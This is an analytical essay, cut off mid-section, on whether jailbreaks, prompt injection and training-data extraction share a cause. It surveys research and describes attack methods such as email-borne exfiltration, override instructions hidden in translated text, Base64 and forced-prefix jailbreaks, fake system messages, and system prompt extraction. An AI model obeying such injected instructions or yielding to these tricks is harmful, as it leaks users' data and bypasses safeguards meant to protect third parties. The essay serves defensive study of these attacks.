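# Are jailbreaks, prompt injection and training data extraction one underlying failure?

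## The three attacks and what a common cause would have to explain

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by continuing the text it is given. Assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Microsoft 365 Copilot run on these models, and people attack them in several ways, some using only text. A jailbreak is a user's input that gets a model to produce what its developer trained or told it to refuse. Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow instructions from a source with no authority to give them. Training data extraction means getting a model to output, exactly or almost exactly, text it stored during training.

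Researchers disagree about how closely these attacks are related. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) traces jailbreaks and prompt injection to one root cause, the use of ordinary language as data, instruction and policy all at once. *From Models to Services* (2026), a survey of models that companies offer over the internet, distinguishes the two. It describes prompt injection as crossing a boundary between parties with different levels of trust, and attributes jailbreaks to conflicts and gaps in the model's training. If all three attacks share a cause, a developer who finds it can hope to fix them together, but if they don't, the developer can learn little about the other two from success against one.

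### How an assistant is made and run

Developers build these systems in stages. In pretraining, they feed a model an immense collection of text, much of it from the internet, and adjust its weights, the many numbers that determine its output, until it gets good at predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word). The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) estimates that this takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialized chips. The result is a base model, which continues whatever text it receives. Given a question, it may produce an answer or more questions, since lists of questions also occur on the internet. Some of the training text ends up in the weights in a form that the model can reproduce, which researchers call memorization.

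Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. According to the US standards agency, NIST (2025), the developer typically continues next-token training on a small, high-quality set of example answers, then collects human comparisons between answers, and finally uses reinforcement learning to reward the kind of answer people preferred. Refusals come mainly from post-training. NIST adds that attackers can later target this training to recover abilities the developer meant to curb.

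A finished assistant receives all its input as one long sequence of tokens. OpenAI's published software library Harmony, for example, turns a system message, a developer message and a user message into a single string of tokens for the model to continue. The model's own earlier replies and reasoning join the same string. Markers in the string show where each message begins and which role, or labeled source, it belongs to. *IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues, 2026) lists four roles in falling order of priority: system, developer, user and tool. Researchers call such a ranking an instruction hierarchy. Nothing in the string enforces the ranking, so the model has to learn from training that a sentence under one label counts for more than the same sentence under another.

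Tools work through the same string. To search a mailbox, for example, the model outputs a request in a fixed format, and the surrounding software runs the search and adds the result to the string as a tool message. So when the assistant opens a stranger's email, the email becomes part of the text that the model continues. NIST compares this to SQL injection, an old database weakness in which an attacker types a command into a web form field meant for a name and the database runs it.

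The *International AI Safety Report* distinguishes the model (GPT-5, in its example) from the system (ChatGPT), which adds an interface, web access and filters that can block harmful inputs or outputs. Test results can depend on which of the two was tested. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports jailbreak tests on the model alone and notes that the classifiers OpenAI runs in production make the same attacks much harder. Here, "safeguard" means both trained refusals inside the model and filters or system controls outside it.

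### One office assistant, attacked three ways

Suppose a company gives its staff an assistant that reads their email, searches shared files and sends messages. The assistant's developer has written a system prompt, a set of hidden instructions at the start of every conversation.

An employee asks the assistant how to make a poisonous gas, and it refuses. In a jailbreak, the employee keeps trying, perhaps by wrapping the request in fiction, using an unusual encoding, or spreading it over a dozen innocent-looking turns, until the assistant answers. The chemistry in the answer comes from the model's weights, and the people in danger are outside the conversation. Current models stop most such attempts. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) ran hundreds of thousands of automated attempts, covering 7,826 harmful requests, against Anthropic's Fable 5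 and Opus 4.8, and a small fraction succeeded.

Now a stranger sends the same employee an email. It includes instructions for any assistant that processes it to gather certain files and send them to an outside address. The employee later makes a legitimate request for a summary of the inbox, and the assistant forwards the files. This is an indirect prompt injection, called indirect because the instructions reach the assistant through an email, web page or tool result, not through a conversation with the attacker.

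Such attacks have worked on real products. *EchoLeak* (2025) describes one that the security group Aim Labs found in Microsoft 365 Copilot. The attacker sends a crafted email. Later, when the user asks Copilot about something sensitive, its reply includes a link to an image, with the sensitive information encoded in the image's web address. When the user's browser tries to load the image, it sends the information to the attacker's server without the user clicking anything. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) describes another attack, an email disguised as a routine follow-up about staff restructuring, which worked half the time in a 2025 test against ChatGPT.

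Newer models resist prompt injection far better. OpenAI's system card gives a resistance rate of 99.79% for GPT-6 Astra on the company's own automated indirect injections, up from 96.23%. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI security, reports on a public challenge in which people sent about 6,000 emails to an assistant running on Claude Opus 4.6 and failed to extract its secret. Willison still advises against using such an assistant where one successful attack would do irreversible damage, because 6,000 failed attempts don't guarantee that a more skilled attacker would also fail.

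The jailbreak and the injection are different kinds of violation. Forwarding files is part of the assistant's job, and it would have been right to comply if the employee had asked, so the injection is a violation because of who gave the instruction. In the jailbreak, the employee's request about poisonous gas is itself the problem, and the assistant should refuse it no matter who makes it. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec*, which explains the company's rules for its models, uses bomb-making as its example of a request where hard safety boundaries come first. Neither users nor developers can override such rules.

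In the last attack, the employee types the opening sentence of a copyrighted novel and asks the assistant to continue. The assistant outputs the following pages nearly verbatim. The model memorized them in pretraining; they were not in any file or email. Here the novelist has the grievance, but with a different passage it might be someone whose phone number once appeared on a public web page. *Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual laboratory test, in which researchers take a 100-token passage from the training data, give the model the first 50 tokens and count a success if it outputs the other 50 exactly.

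System prompt extraction is a borderline case. The employee asks the assistant to repeat everything that came before the first question, and it prints the developer's hidden instructions. As with the novel, the output is a confidential text recited word for word. NIST cites research in which a handful of fixed queries of this sort recovered more than 60% of the prompts for certain combinations of model and dataset. But the hidden instructions were in the current input, so the developer can remove them by deleting them there, whereas removing the novel requires changing the weights. The user's request also conflicts with the developer's instruction to keep something secret, so system prompt extraction has something in common with injection.

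The table sets out the four for the office assistant. The properties follow NIST's categories, loosely.

| Attack | Attacker | Victim | Property violated | Where the exposed content or power sits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak | The employee | People the answer could help to harm | Limits on misuse | Weights |
| Indirect prompt injection | The stranger who wrote the email | The employee and the company | Integrity of the assistant's actions, often privacy too | Tools, and private files they bring into the input |
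| Training data extraction | The employee | The author of the passage, or a person it describes | Privacy or copyright | Weights |
| System prompt extraction | The employee | The developer who wrote the instructions | Confidentiality | Input |

Which attacks look alike depends on the column. By attacker, the injection stands alone. By location, the jailbreak belongs with the recited novel.

The definitions of jailbreaking and prompt injection overlap. Prompt injection also has a direct form, in which the user overrides the developer's instructions, and OpenAI's system card counts such overrides as injections. Suppose the office assistant's system prompt forbids legal advice and an employee gets it to give some anyway. This is a jailbreak because the developer told the model to refuse, and a direct injection because the user had no authority to cancel the rule. A finding that jailbreaks and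 direct injections go together is therefore partly true by definition. It is more informative to compare jailbreaks with indirect injection, and both with data extraction.

### What "one failure" could mean

In the weakest sense, a common cause is a shared precondition, something without which none of the attacks could happen. The claim that language serves as data, instruction and policy at once describes such a precondition, at least for jailbreaks and injection. So does NIST's remark that models lack separate channels for data and instructions. A real precondition can still explain little. Phishing and emailing a payslip to the wrong colleague both depend on email, but nobody would investigate them as a single fault.

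A shared mechanism is a much stronger claim. It holds that one process inside the model goes wrong in the same way when the employee gets the recipe, when the stranger gets the files and when the model outputs the novel. Researchers can look for such a process by recording the numbers a model computes while it reads an input. In open models, they can also change those numbers and see how the output changes.

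Another possible sign of a common cause is a shared remedy, one change that makes all the attacks harder. Guo and colleagues describe the instruction hierarchy as key to defense against jailbreaks, system prompt extraction and injection of agents (assistants that act through tools), but they don't list training data extraction. Even a remedy that worked against all three attacks would be poor evidence of a shared mechanism. For example, OpenAI has a control that checks whether ChatGPT is about to send information from a conversation to a third party, and either asks the user to confirm or blocks the transfer. It would stop both our stranger's theft and a leak caused by a plain mistake, because it acts after the model has already gone wrong. Conversely, the attacks might share a mechanism that nobody yet knows how to fix.

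### How to tell whether a cause is shared

Similar symptoms are a bad guide to whether the attacks share a cause. All the attacks end with the system producing text or taking an action that its developer did not want, but so do ordinary errors such as a mistake in arithmetic. Even within one class of attack, the same symptom can have different causes. In August and September 2025, Ahmed and colleagues tried to extract whole books from four commercial models. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 continued the first *Harry Potter* novel on request, and the researchers recovered 76.8% of it from Gemini and 70.3% from Grok. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 refused at first, so the researchers sent randomly garbled versions of the request until one worked, which took 258 tries for Claude and 5,179 for GPT-4.1. Claude then output 95.8% of the book, while GPT-4.1 stopped after the first chapter. Someone who saw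 only the pages from Gemini and Claude could not tell that Claude had refused at first and Gemini had not.

A candidate for the common cause should pass three tests. First, it should be present in every class of attack. A candidate can pass this test just by being vague. "The model processes untrusted text" is true of every successful attack, but also of all 6,000 emails that failed. A useful candidate must be something that could be absent, so that researchers can check whether it is present when a model outputs the poisonous gas recipe and when it outputs the novel.

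Changing a common cause should also change how often every class of attack succeeds. GPT-6 Astra resists both jailbreaks and injections better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, but this doesn't show that one underlying weakness has shrunk. OpenAI worked on both kinds of robustness in the same model, so both numbers would have risen even if the two weaknesses were unrelated. The informative experiment is to train a model against one class of attack and measure how often another class succeeds. If the second class also succeeds less often, the defense shows transfer.

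Even transfer can be spurious. Guo and colleagues warn that a model can appear to solve system prompt extraction by refusing too much. A model that refused everything would score perfectly against every attack in the table but be useless for office work, so a fair test includes legitimate requests. It also matters whether the attacks are static (a fixed list) or adaptive (revised by the attacker against the particular defense), because a defense that only recognizes the listed attacks may look like a deeper repair until an attacker rewrites them.

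The hardest requirement is that the cause should predict which attacks will succeed. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (Chang, Kuo et al., 2026) shows how demanding this is. The researchers pretrained small models on 25 mixtures of data, three times per mixture, each time with a different random seed (the number that determines the random parts of training). They then gave two copies of each base model the same safety training, again with different seeds, which produced 150 models. They tried the same set of jailbreak prompts on every model, 20 times per prompt, and compared how often each prompt avoided a refusal.

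Two copies that shared a pretraining run agreed almost perfectly, with a correlation of 0.984. The correlation fell to 0.811 when only the pretraining seed differed, and slightly further, to 0.779, with a different data mixture. The most effective of 91 attack templates stayed the same in 67% of pairs after a new safety-training seed, but in only 27% after a new pretraining seed.

A correlation of 0.811 is still high, so part of what makes a prompt dangerous is general, and a theory could explain it. But a theory based only on the training recipe would predict the same weak spots in every model trained with it, and these models had different ones. The experiment covered only jailbreaks, on models far smaller than commercial ones, so it leaves open whether injection and extraction vary as much from run to run. If they do, researchers would have to be able to measure a proposed common cause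 in a particular model before anyone attacks it, and use that measurement to predict which forbidden requests, emails and passages the model will get wrong.

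## The view that models fail to separate authority from content

When the office assistant forwards files on a stranger's orders, it obeys someone with no right to give them. According to the first unifying account, jailbreaks and prompt injection both happen because a model doesn't reliably connect an instruction with whether its source has the right to give it. The idea comes from computer security, where engineers had already found a similar fault in databases and telephone exchanges.

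### Orders and data in one channel

In September 2022, Riley Goodside asked OpenAI's GPT-3 model to translate an English text into French. The text contained an instruction to ignore the request and print a joke phrase instead, and GPT-3 printed the phrase. A day later, *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* (Willison, 2022) proposed the name "prompt injection" because of the parallel with SQL injection.

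Programs send commands to databases in a language called SQL. The weakness arises when a website's programmer builds each command by pasting in whatever a visitor typed as a name, with a quotation mark on either side. The visitor can type a quotation mark, which ends the name early, and then a command to delete the whole table of users. The database receives a single line of SQL and runs all of it. Developers were building GPT-3 applications the same way, by pasting a user's text onto their own instructions.

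Parameterized queries are a good remedy for injection in databases. The programmer sends the command with a placeholder where a name should go and sends the name separately. The database then treats it as a name, whatever it contains. Willison hoped for a version of GPT-3 that would also take instructions and data separately. A reader replied that one OpenAI model already did, and that injections in its data field still worked. By April 2023, Willison thought the remedy would be "extremely difficult, if not impossible" to implement on the current architecture.

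The remedy doesn't carry over to prompts because it depends on SQL's formal grammar. A database can determine exactly where a command ends and a name begins. SQL injection therefore exploits a programmer's syntax mistake, and correcting the syntax removes the weakness. *I don’t know how to solve prompt injection* (Willison, 2022) quotes a programmer known as glyph, who pointed out that prompts have no such syntax to correct. Giving the developer two separate input fields doesn't help much if the model processes both in the same way.

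*LLMs' Data-Control Path Insecurity*, an essay on the security expert Bruce Schneier's blog, compares language models to the American pay phones of the 1960s. Anyone could call for free by playing a 2,600-hertz tone into the phone. AT&T could change its tones or try to keep them secret, but commands to the telephone switch traveled along the same path as callers' voices, so callers could imitate the new tones too. Signaling System 7, a standard from the 1980s, fixed this by giving the commands a separate channel. The essay argues that language models can't separate commands from data in this way, because people want the data to affect what a model does. For example, an assistant's summary of an email has to depend on what the email says.

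In December 2025 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned against comparing prompt injection to SQL injection. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, the centre's technical director for platforms research, worries that security staff who know SQL injection will expect an equally complete cure. Databases distinguish instructions from data, and parameterized queries enforce that distinction. A language model only predicts the next token, so training it to favor instructions, or marking part of its input as data, adds a distinction that the underlying technology doesn't have. David C therefore prefers to call the model an "inherently confusable deputy", meaning a privileged helper that a less privileged person can trick into misusing its powers, and advises developers to limit what it can do when tricked.

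This view is about whether models can guarantee resistance, so high resistance rates don't refute it. GPT-6 Astra can resist nearly all of OpenAI's automated injections without having a firm internal boundary between authority and content. But the lack of a boundary doesn't explain why one model resists far more attacks than another. A later essay, Schneier on Security's *Why AI Keeps Falling for Prompt Injection Attacks*, is more cautious than the comparison with pay phones might suggest. It says nobody knows how much of the problem is inherent in language models and how much comes from how companies train them.

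### Putting a number on the separation

Lack of separation is more useful as a theory if it comes in measurable amounts. Zverev, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Separate Instructions from Data?*, define one such measure. They treat a model *g* as a function with two slots, one for instructions and one for data. Take a task *s*, some data *d* and a probe *x*, which is a short extra request. Run the model once with the probe in the data slot and once with the probe in the instruction slot, and measure the difference *D* between the two distributions of possible outputs. The separation score is the average difference over many such triples:

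sep(*g*) = average of *D*( *g*(*s*, *x* + *d*), *g*(*s* + *x*, *d*) )

A model that joined the two slots into one text would behave the same way both times and score zero, while a model that never carried out requests in the data slot would score high.

Nobody can list all of a model's possible outputs, so in practice the researchers look for a telltale word. In one of their examples, the task is to say whether a text about a product launch is positive, negative or neutral, and the probe is a question about what a group of crows is called. The answer, "murder", almost never appears when a model is only classifying such a text, so if it appears, the model has answered the probe.

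The practical score counts only the items where the telltale word appears when the probe is in the instruction slot. It is the share of those items where the word does not appear when the probe is in the data slot. Suppose a model produces the word in eight of ten items when the probe is an instruction, and in six of those eight when the probe is data. Its separation score is 2/8, or 25%. Its utility score, the share of probes it answers when they are instructions, is 8/10, or 80%.

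On 9,160 items, nine models from 2024 or earlier scored between 13.3% and 73.2%, and the larger or newer model in a family was usually worse at separating instructions from data. None of the probes was an attack, so the weakness exists even without an attacker. However, the researchers put the instructions in the system message and the data in the user message. Developers train models to answer users, so some of the apparent failures were models doing what they were trained to do.

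When the prompt told GPT-4 to treat the user's text only as data, its score rose from 20.8% to 95.3%, and its utility rose too. This is evidence against blaming the single channel alone, because the channel hadn't changed. Zverev and colleagues are wary of the result, partly because GPT-4 had helped to write the test. The model also still answered hundreds of probes that it should not have answered. Additional training raised the average score of seven open models from 37.5% to 95.5%, but lowered their average utility from 67.8% to 50.0%. The researchers suspect that a real solution will need a new architecture. *ASIDE* (2025) proposes one and uses the same score as its main measure.

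### A proof, and what it proves

Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, go further and argue that perfect prevention of prompt injection is impossible in models of the usual design. They start from embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent tokens inside a model. The word "write" has the same embedding in a developer's instructions as in a stranger's email. Now suppose an ideal observer sees only such internal numbers and has to guess whether they came from trusted or untrusted text, each being equally likely. The observer's error rate is

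½ × (1 − TV)

where TV, the total variation distance, is 1 if the numbers for trusted and untrusted text never overlap and 0 if they have the same distribution. Any overlap leaves some error. The proof adds that untrusted text feeds into the same computation that decides on refusals and tool use, and that a finite amount of training can't cover the infinitely many ways of encoding a message.

Overlap is certain in the embeddings themselves. But a model's output also depends on its later layers, which mix in information from the surrounding text, including the role markers. Pant and colleagues assume overlap in these layers without proving it. The error could also be very small. It would be 1% with a TV of 0.98 and 0.01% with a TV of 0.9998.

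The theorem also protects an odd property for this debate, which is that refusals and tool decisions depend on what untrusted text means and not on how it is encoded. The theorem therefore covers a jailbreak in which a meaningless string after a harmful request turns a refusal into an answer, and Pant and colleagues count this as the same kind of violation as an injection. But they define "same meaning" narrowly, so that two texts match only if their only differences are encoding or meaningless additions. A model that obeyed every stranger's order in every encoding would satisfy this requirement. The proof unifies failures that involve sensitivity to irrelevant variation, but a model without that sensitivity can still fail to distinguish who has the authority to instruct it.

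The theorem does not apply to designs that process trusted and untrusted text in separate networks, or to designs that block untrusted text from influencing trusted computation. It also does not apply to systems where a program outside the model decides which tools may run.

### From two categories to a ranking

An office assistant needs more than two categories, because its user may give it orders but may not cancel the developer's. In *The Instruction Hierarchy*, Wallace, Xiao and colleagues (2024) build on this to argue that a lack of instruction privileges underlies jailbreaks, system prompt extraction, and both direct and indirect injection. They compare language models with an operating system, which gives full access only to its core, the kernel, and limited rights to ordinary programs. A language model, they write, treats every instruction as if it came from the kernel.

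Under the hierarchy, a model should still follow lower-ranked instructions that are consistent with higher-ranked ones. If a developer sets up a car sales assistant, the model should comply when a customer asks it to speak Spanish, because that fits the developer's purpose, but not when the customer tells it to sell a car for a dollar. Wallace and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 Turbo on both kinds of request. For most of the bad ones, they trained it to give the answer it would have given if it had never seen the request. System prompt extraction also counts as a bad request, because the user is trying to overrule the developer's demand for secrecy.

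Guo and colleagues turn the ranking into an exact rule. The set of allowed responses, *B*, starts as the set of all possible responses. The rule then goes through the roles in order of priority. Each role's instructions define a set of acceptable responses, *C*. If *B* and *C* overlap, *B* becomes *B* ∩ *C*. Otherwise, *B* stays the same and that role's instructions have no effect.

In the paper's example, a system message forbids the model to reveal a PIN, and a user asks for it. The table adds a developer and a web page.

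| Role | Instruction | Fits with what stands? | Responses still allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| System | Never reveal the PIN | Yes | Anything without the PIN |
| Developer | Answer in French | Yes | French, without the PIN |
| User | Tell me the PIN | No | French, without the PIN |
| Tool (a web page) | Include a link to this site | Yes | French, without the PIN, with the link |

The rule overrides the user's instruction, as intended, but it allows the web page's request for a link because no higher-ranked instruction forbids links. Wallace and colleagues treat almost exactly this request as an injection and train the model to ignore it. The rule also allows the request in the stranger's email to the office assistant, because forwarding the files doesn't conflict with summarizing the inbox. Guo and colleagues want to prevent this too, since they call tool messages untrusted and train against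 injections. To exclude such requests, the rule needs a further principle that web pages and emails may not add tasks.

In *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks*, Kariyappa and Suh (2026) define an instruction as also conflicting with a higher one if it takes the model outside the scope that the higher-ranking parties authorized. This definition covers the stolen files, but it requires the model to judge what the employee's request implicitly allowed, which is much harder than comparing ranks.

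### Making room for jailbreaks

Jailbreaks fit into the ranking if the safety policy is treated as the highest instruction. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the company's rules this way. Each policy and each instruction has an authority level, and hard safety rules sit at the "root" or "system" level. On this view, the employee who asks for a poisonous gas recipe is a user trying to overrule the highest authority. Guo and colleagues make the conflict explicit by writing a safety policy into the system prompt, so that the model has two messages to compare.

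The prohibition on giving out the recipe usually isn't in the input. An assistant can refuse with an empty system prompt because post-training changed its weights. The employee's request is then the only instruction in the input, so under a literal reading of the rule there is no conflict and the model should answer.

A theory of why jailbreaks succeed has to describe what happens inside the model. Treating the policy as an invisible message above all the others is reasonable as a statement of what a model ought to do. But OpenAI calls its published rules "an interface, not an implementation", so they needn't describe the model's internal workings, and nobody can infer from the published ranking that a model weighs two authorities when it refuses. Wallace and colleagues concede that jailbreaks often don't conflict with earlier instructions. They left jailbreaks out of their training data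 to test whether the hierarchy would generalize to them, and found some improvement. Zverev and colleagues treat jailbreaks as a separate problem.

*A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (Siu, He and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difference with a genuine, logged-in researcher who asks a biology assistant for instructions to weaponize anthrax. The researcher is an authorized source, but the request is unacceptable because of its objective. Safety training sets the boundary between acceptable and unacceptable objectives. A model could attribute every word to the right person and still fail to recognize a dangerous request presented as fiction.

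Some jailbreaks rely on false authority, as when a user writes a fake system message announcing that safety mode is off. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) argue that models infer the source of text from how it sounds and not from its label. They count a jailbreak as prompt injection only if it impersonates a more privileged role. That limit is sensible, though it excludes jailbreaks that wrap a request in fiction.

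The later Schneier essay avoids this limit by widening the theory. In its example, when a customer asks for the contents of the cash drawer, a fast-food worker considers both who is asking and what is appropriate in the job, while a language model reduces all such context to similarity between texts. On this account, the email thief and the employee with the fictional story exploit the same poor grasp of context. This may well be true, but a poor grasp of context would also explain a misunderstood joke, and it gives researchers much less to measure than a failure to track who has authority.

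### The same email as data and as a request

A more basic objection is that no text is an instruction or data in itself. Kariyappa and Suh give the example of someone outside a company emailing to ask when its next model will come out. The question is something to report if the user wants a summary of new emails, but a request to act on if the user wants the assistant to reply to them. No label attached to the email in advance could be right in both cases.

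*Semantic Overlays* (2026) proposes a way of marking text as data inside a model. The attacks that still succeeded were all cases where the developer had told the model to follow the steps in a document, which gave the marked text the developer's authority. The paper compares this to using eval(), a command that runs any text as program code, on input from a stranger. The model behaved erratically when the developer's instruction included an exception. The researchers told it to follow a document's procedure but never to produce a certain string, and then gave it procedures that would produce the string. Across six nearly identical versions of one test, the results split four to two.

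Defenders of the view can answer that a model has to track authority rather than grammatical form, and that authority can depend on context without being arbitrary. Kariyappa and Suh give any instruction in the email the rank of its source. When the user asks for a reply, the outsider's question does become a request, but its rank is low, so the system prompt's rule against sharing project details outside the company overrides it.

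Siu and colleagues give a similar answer. They call an instruction an indirect injection only if it comes from an unauthorized source *and* the resulting action doesn't serve the user's task. In their example, a cooking website has an instruction to bake something at 350°F, and a malicious page has one to email out all the user's data. Both sources are unauthorized, but only the second instruction is an injection, because setting the oven temperature serves the user's task.

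I think this reply succeeds, but it makes the view less simple. A database doesn't need to determine whether a visitor's name serves the purpose of the query, whereas an assistant has to determine what the user would want. Siu and colleagues describe the functions that would do this as ideals that real systems can only approximate. Their framework is also inconsistent in one case, where a user asks the assistant to order ingredients and the recipe page includes an instruction to use a particular payment method. They call following this instruction a violation because only the user may choose how to pay. But their general definition permits an action from an unauthorized source whenever it serves the task, as this payment does, so it would allow the payment. The hard part is deciding how much authority the user delegated, and marking the recipe as data wouldn't settle that.

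The reply also affects what the separation score can measure. The score suits tasks like judging the tone of a text, where the model should never act on the data. A model that scored perfectly by never acting on data could not follow a recipe when a user asked it to.

Even a model that tracks authority correctly may not act on it. Kariyappa and Suh divide instruction-following into finding the relevant instructions, deciding which take priority, and producing a response that complies. They read the written reasoning of three recent models and found that the stage that failed most often depended on the model, the task and the length of the conversation. In one test, the system prompt contained a secret code, and the user asked for the system instructions as pseudocode. The model noted in its reasoning that it mustn't reveal the code, then included it in the answer. This was a failure to respect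 authority, but the model hadn't mistaken the user for the developer.

### A recited book with no one giving orders

A base model that recites a novel in the usual extraction test has been given only the opening of a text, with no system message, user role or request. Under the rule of Guo and colleagues, every response is allowed. The model has continued the text, as pretraining taught it to, and hasn't let a lower-ranking instruction override a higher one. Even perfect knowledge of who wrote each token in the input wouldn't change the result.

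Most people who hold this view don't claim that it explains training data extraction. Wallace and colleagues leave extraction off their list of attacks. Pant and colleagues are concerned with decisions about refusals, tool use, routing requests and writing to memory, which don't include reciting a novel. The earlier Schneier essay does count training data among the data that gets mixed up with commands, but the concern there is attackers who plant malicious instructions in it to control the model later. In extraction, the model outputs training text, and that text doesn't control anything.

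The instruction hierarchy ranks the parties who may direct the model. A novelist's authority to permit recitation of a book is of a different kind, and the novelist isn't one of those parties. A developer could add a top-ranking rule against reciting copyrighted books. Extraction from the assistant would then fit the hierarchy about as well as a jailbreak does, with the same difficulty if the rule exists only in the weights. This might help explain why Claude 3.7 Sonnet at first refused to continue *Harry Potter* and then did so. It wouldn't explain how nearly the whole book came to be in the weights, and it wouldn't apply to Gemini 2.5 Pro, which didn't refuse in the first place.

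## The view that trained behavior depends on context and can be displaced

A theory about authority explains little about a base model that recites a novel, because the model isn't disobeying anyone. On another unifying account, post-training adds behavior to the base model, such as refusing some requests, that appears when the input resembles the conversations in the post-training data. On this account, the model keeps its older abilities and memorized text, and an attacker succeeds by supplying a context in which the added behavior is weak.

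*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes a harmless example. When Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 received a request for a poem about cats without the usual markers of a conversation, it didn't write a poem. It continued the text as if the request were a line in a programmer's notebook file, and filled in the file's technical settings. The model could still write poems, but nothing in the input indicated that it should respond as an assistant.

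### Two gaps in safety training

Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023), in *Jailbroken*, proposed two reasons why safety training fails, both about context. One is *competing objectives*. Developers train the same model to predict text, follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, and an attacker can write a prompt that puts these goals in conflict. In the paper's mild example, a user asks what tools would cut down a stop sign. GPT-4 refused the plain question but answered when the user also told it to begin with a cheerful phrase of agreement. Post-training had rewarded GPT-4 for following harmless instructions like that one, and in ordinary text a refusal rarely comes after an enthusiastic opening.

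The attack no longer worked when the researchers replaced the opening with "Hello!" A related attack banned words that refusals usually contain. When the researchers reversed those rules to encourage apologies, GPT-4 gave no forbidden answers. These controls make it unlikely that the attacks worked merely because extra instructions distracted the model.

The other reason is *mismatched generalization*. Pretraining covers far more kinds of text than safety training does, so a model can understand a request in a form it never learned to refuse. Claude v1.3 refused the stop sign question in English but answered when the question was written in Base64, which encodes data as letters, digits and a few symbols. The model probably learned Base64 from the internet, and its safety training probably included few requests written that way.

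Attacks built on these two ideas succeeded on all 32 prompts the researchers took from the developers' own safety tests, and on more than 96% of all the prompts they tried. Both models are long obsolete. Wei and colleagues argued that making models larger would not close the gaps, since a larger model also learns to read more kinds of disguised requests. They didn't argue that wider safety training would be useless, so the greater resistance of current models does not contradict their argument.

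Their categories explain successful attacks better than they predict them. Almost any jailbreak can count as a conflict of objectives once it has worked. Mismatched generalization is easier to check, as long as one knows what the safety training covered. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) tries to make both ideas more precise by classifying attacks according to the language domains in a model's training data.

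### Safety a few tokens deep

A model's reply is also part of its context, because the model reads each token it has produced before choosing the next. Safety training might therefore be strong at the start of a reply and weak further in. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, measured this on open models from the Llama and Gemma families. They took 330 harmful requests and paired each with a harmful answer. They then fed the request and the first part of the answer to a base model and to its safety-trained version, and compared the probabilities that the two gave to every possible next token *v*:

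*D* = sum over *v* of *p*<sub>trained</sub>(*v*) × log( *p*<sub>trained</sub>(*v*) / *p*<sub>base</sub>(*v*) )

This quantity, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when the models agree and grows as they differ more. It was large for the first few tokens of the answer and much smaller afterwards, so once a harmful answer was under way, the safety-trained model continued it much as the base model would have. When the researchers started the model's reply with tokens from the harmful answer, the share of harmful replies rose from near zero to over 50% as they added more tokens.

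In one experiment, the base version of Llama-2-7B, which has had no safety training, gave harmful answers to 68.6% of harmful requests. When its replies had to start with "I apologize, but I cannot", the figure fell to 2.1%. A model can therefore look safe after learning little more than to begin with a refusal. The usual training methods do little to discourage this shortcut. People who write example answers hardly ever write one that starts out harmful and then refuses. Reinforcement learning scores the model's own replies, so a model that always opens with an apology is never penalized for what it would have done after a different opening.

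Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, add a mathematical explanation. After the first words of a refusal, a base model already gives the rest a high probability, so training has little left to correct there. They prove that if the model gives the next token a probability above 1 − ε, the squared sensitivity of its probabilities to the scores they are computed from is below 2ε. The training signal at that position therefore shrinks as ε does.

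However, that sensitivity cannot exceed ¼, so the bound is informative only for probabilities above 0.875. In the paper's measurements on two Llama models, probabilities rise steeply after the first few tokens, but the paper argues that values of around 0.5 are already high for ordinary language. The theorem applies to an idealized model, and real models show a weaker form of the same tendency.

Lyu and colleagues also correct the emphasis on depth. They found that inserting a short harmful passage into a reply could make the rest of the reply harmful, even after a long stretch of refusal. At any position, the model tends to continue whatever it has most recently begun. Because longer refusals do not prevent this, Lyu and colleagues propose training models to abandon a harmful continuation wherever it starts.

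Safety training can be made less shallow. Qi and colleagues did this by including examples that start harmfully and then turn into refusals, which made several common attacks less effective. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) trained three models in stages and found that total suppression of unsafe tokens was about three times that of a standard method. Between tokens 20 and 100, average suppression rose from 3.3 to 9.0. *ShallowDefend* (2026) trained a model to assess a conversation before answering, and found the largest changes around the point where the model commits to a decision.

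The weak spot isn't always in the first few tokens of the reply, though that was a good description of chat models in 2024. Many recent models write out their reasoning before they reply, and *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) tracked an internal signal of refusal through that reasoning. In vulnerable models, the signal fell sharply at the end, over the fixed tokens that close the reasoning. The paper traces the fall to a small number of attention heads, the components that carry information from one token to another.

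The idea of a thin layer over a more capable model has held up better. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) found that a model's assessment that a reply is harmful persists deep into the reply, though researchers could read it clearly only by inserting the marker that normally opens an assistant's turn. The view predicts roughly this, since the model has the relevant knowledge throughout and a cue from its training brings it out. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) found that, in the model where researchers intervened directly, the decision to refuse depended on a narrow representation of harm and hardly at all on the broader representations the model uses to judge right and wrong.

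### The model as a mixture

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, turn the view into mathematics. They write the probability that a model gives to any text as a weighted sum of two components, an ill-behaved one, *P*₋, and a well-behaved one, *P*₊:

*P*(text) = α *P*₋(text) + (1 − α) *P*₊(text)

The weight α is what the ill-behaved component has before any prompt, and safety training makes it small. A prompt then shifts the weights by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on evidence:

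odds of *P*₋ after the prompt = α / (1 − α) × *P*₋(prompt) / *P*₊(prompt)

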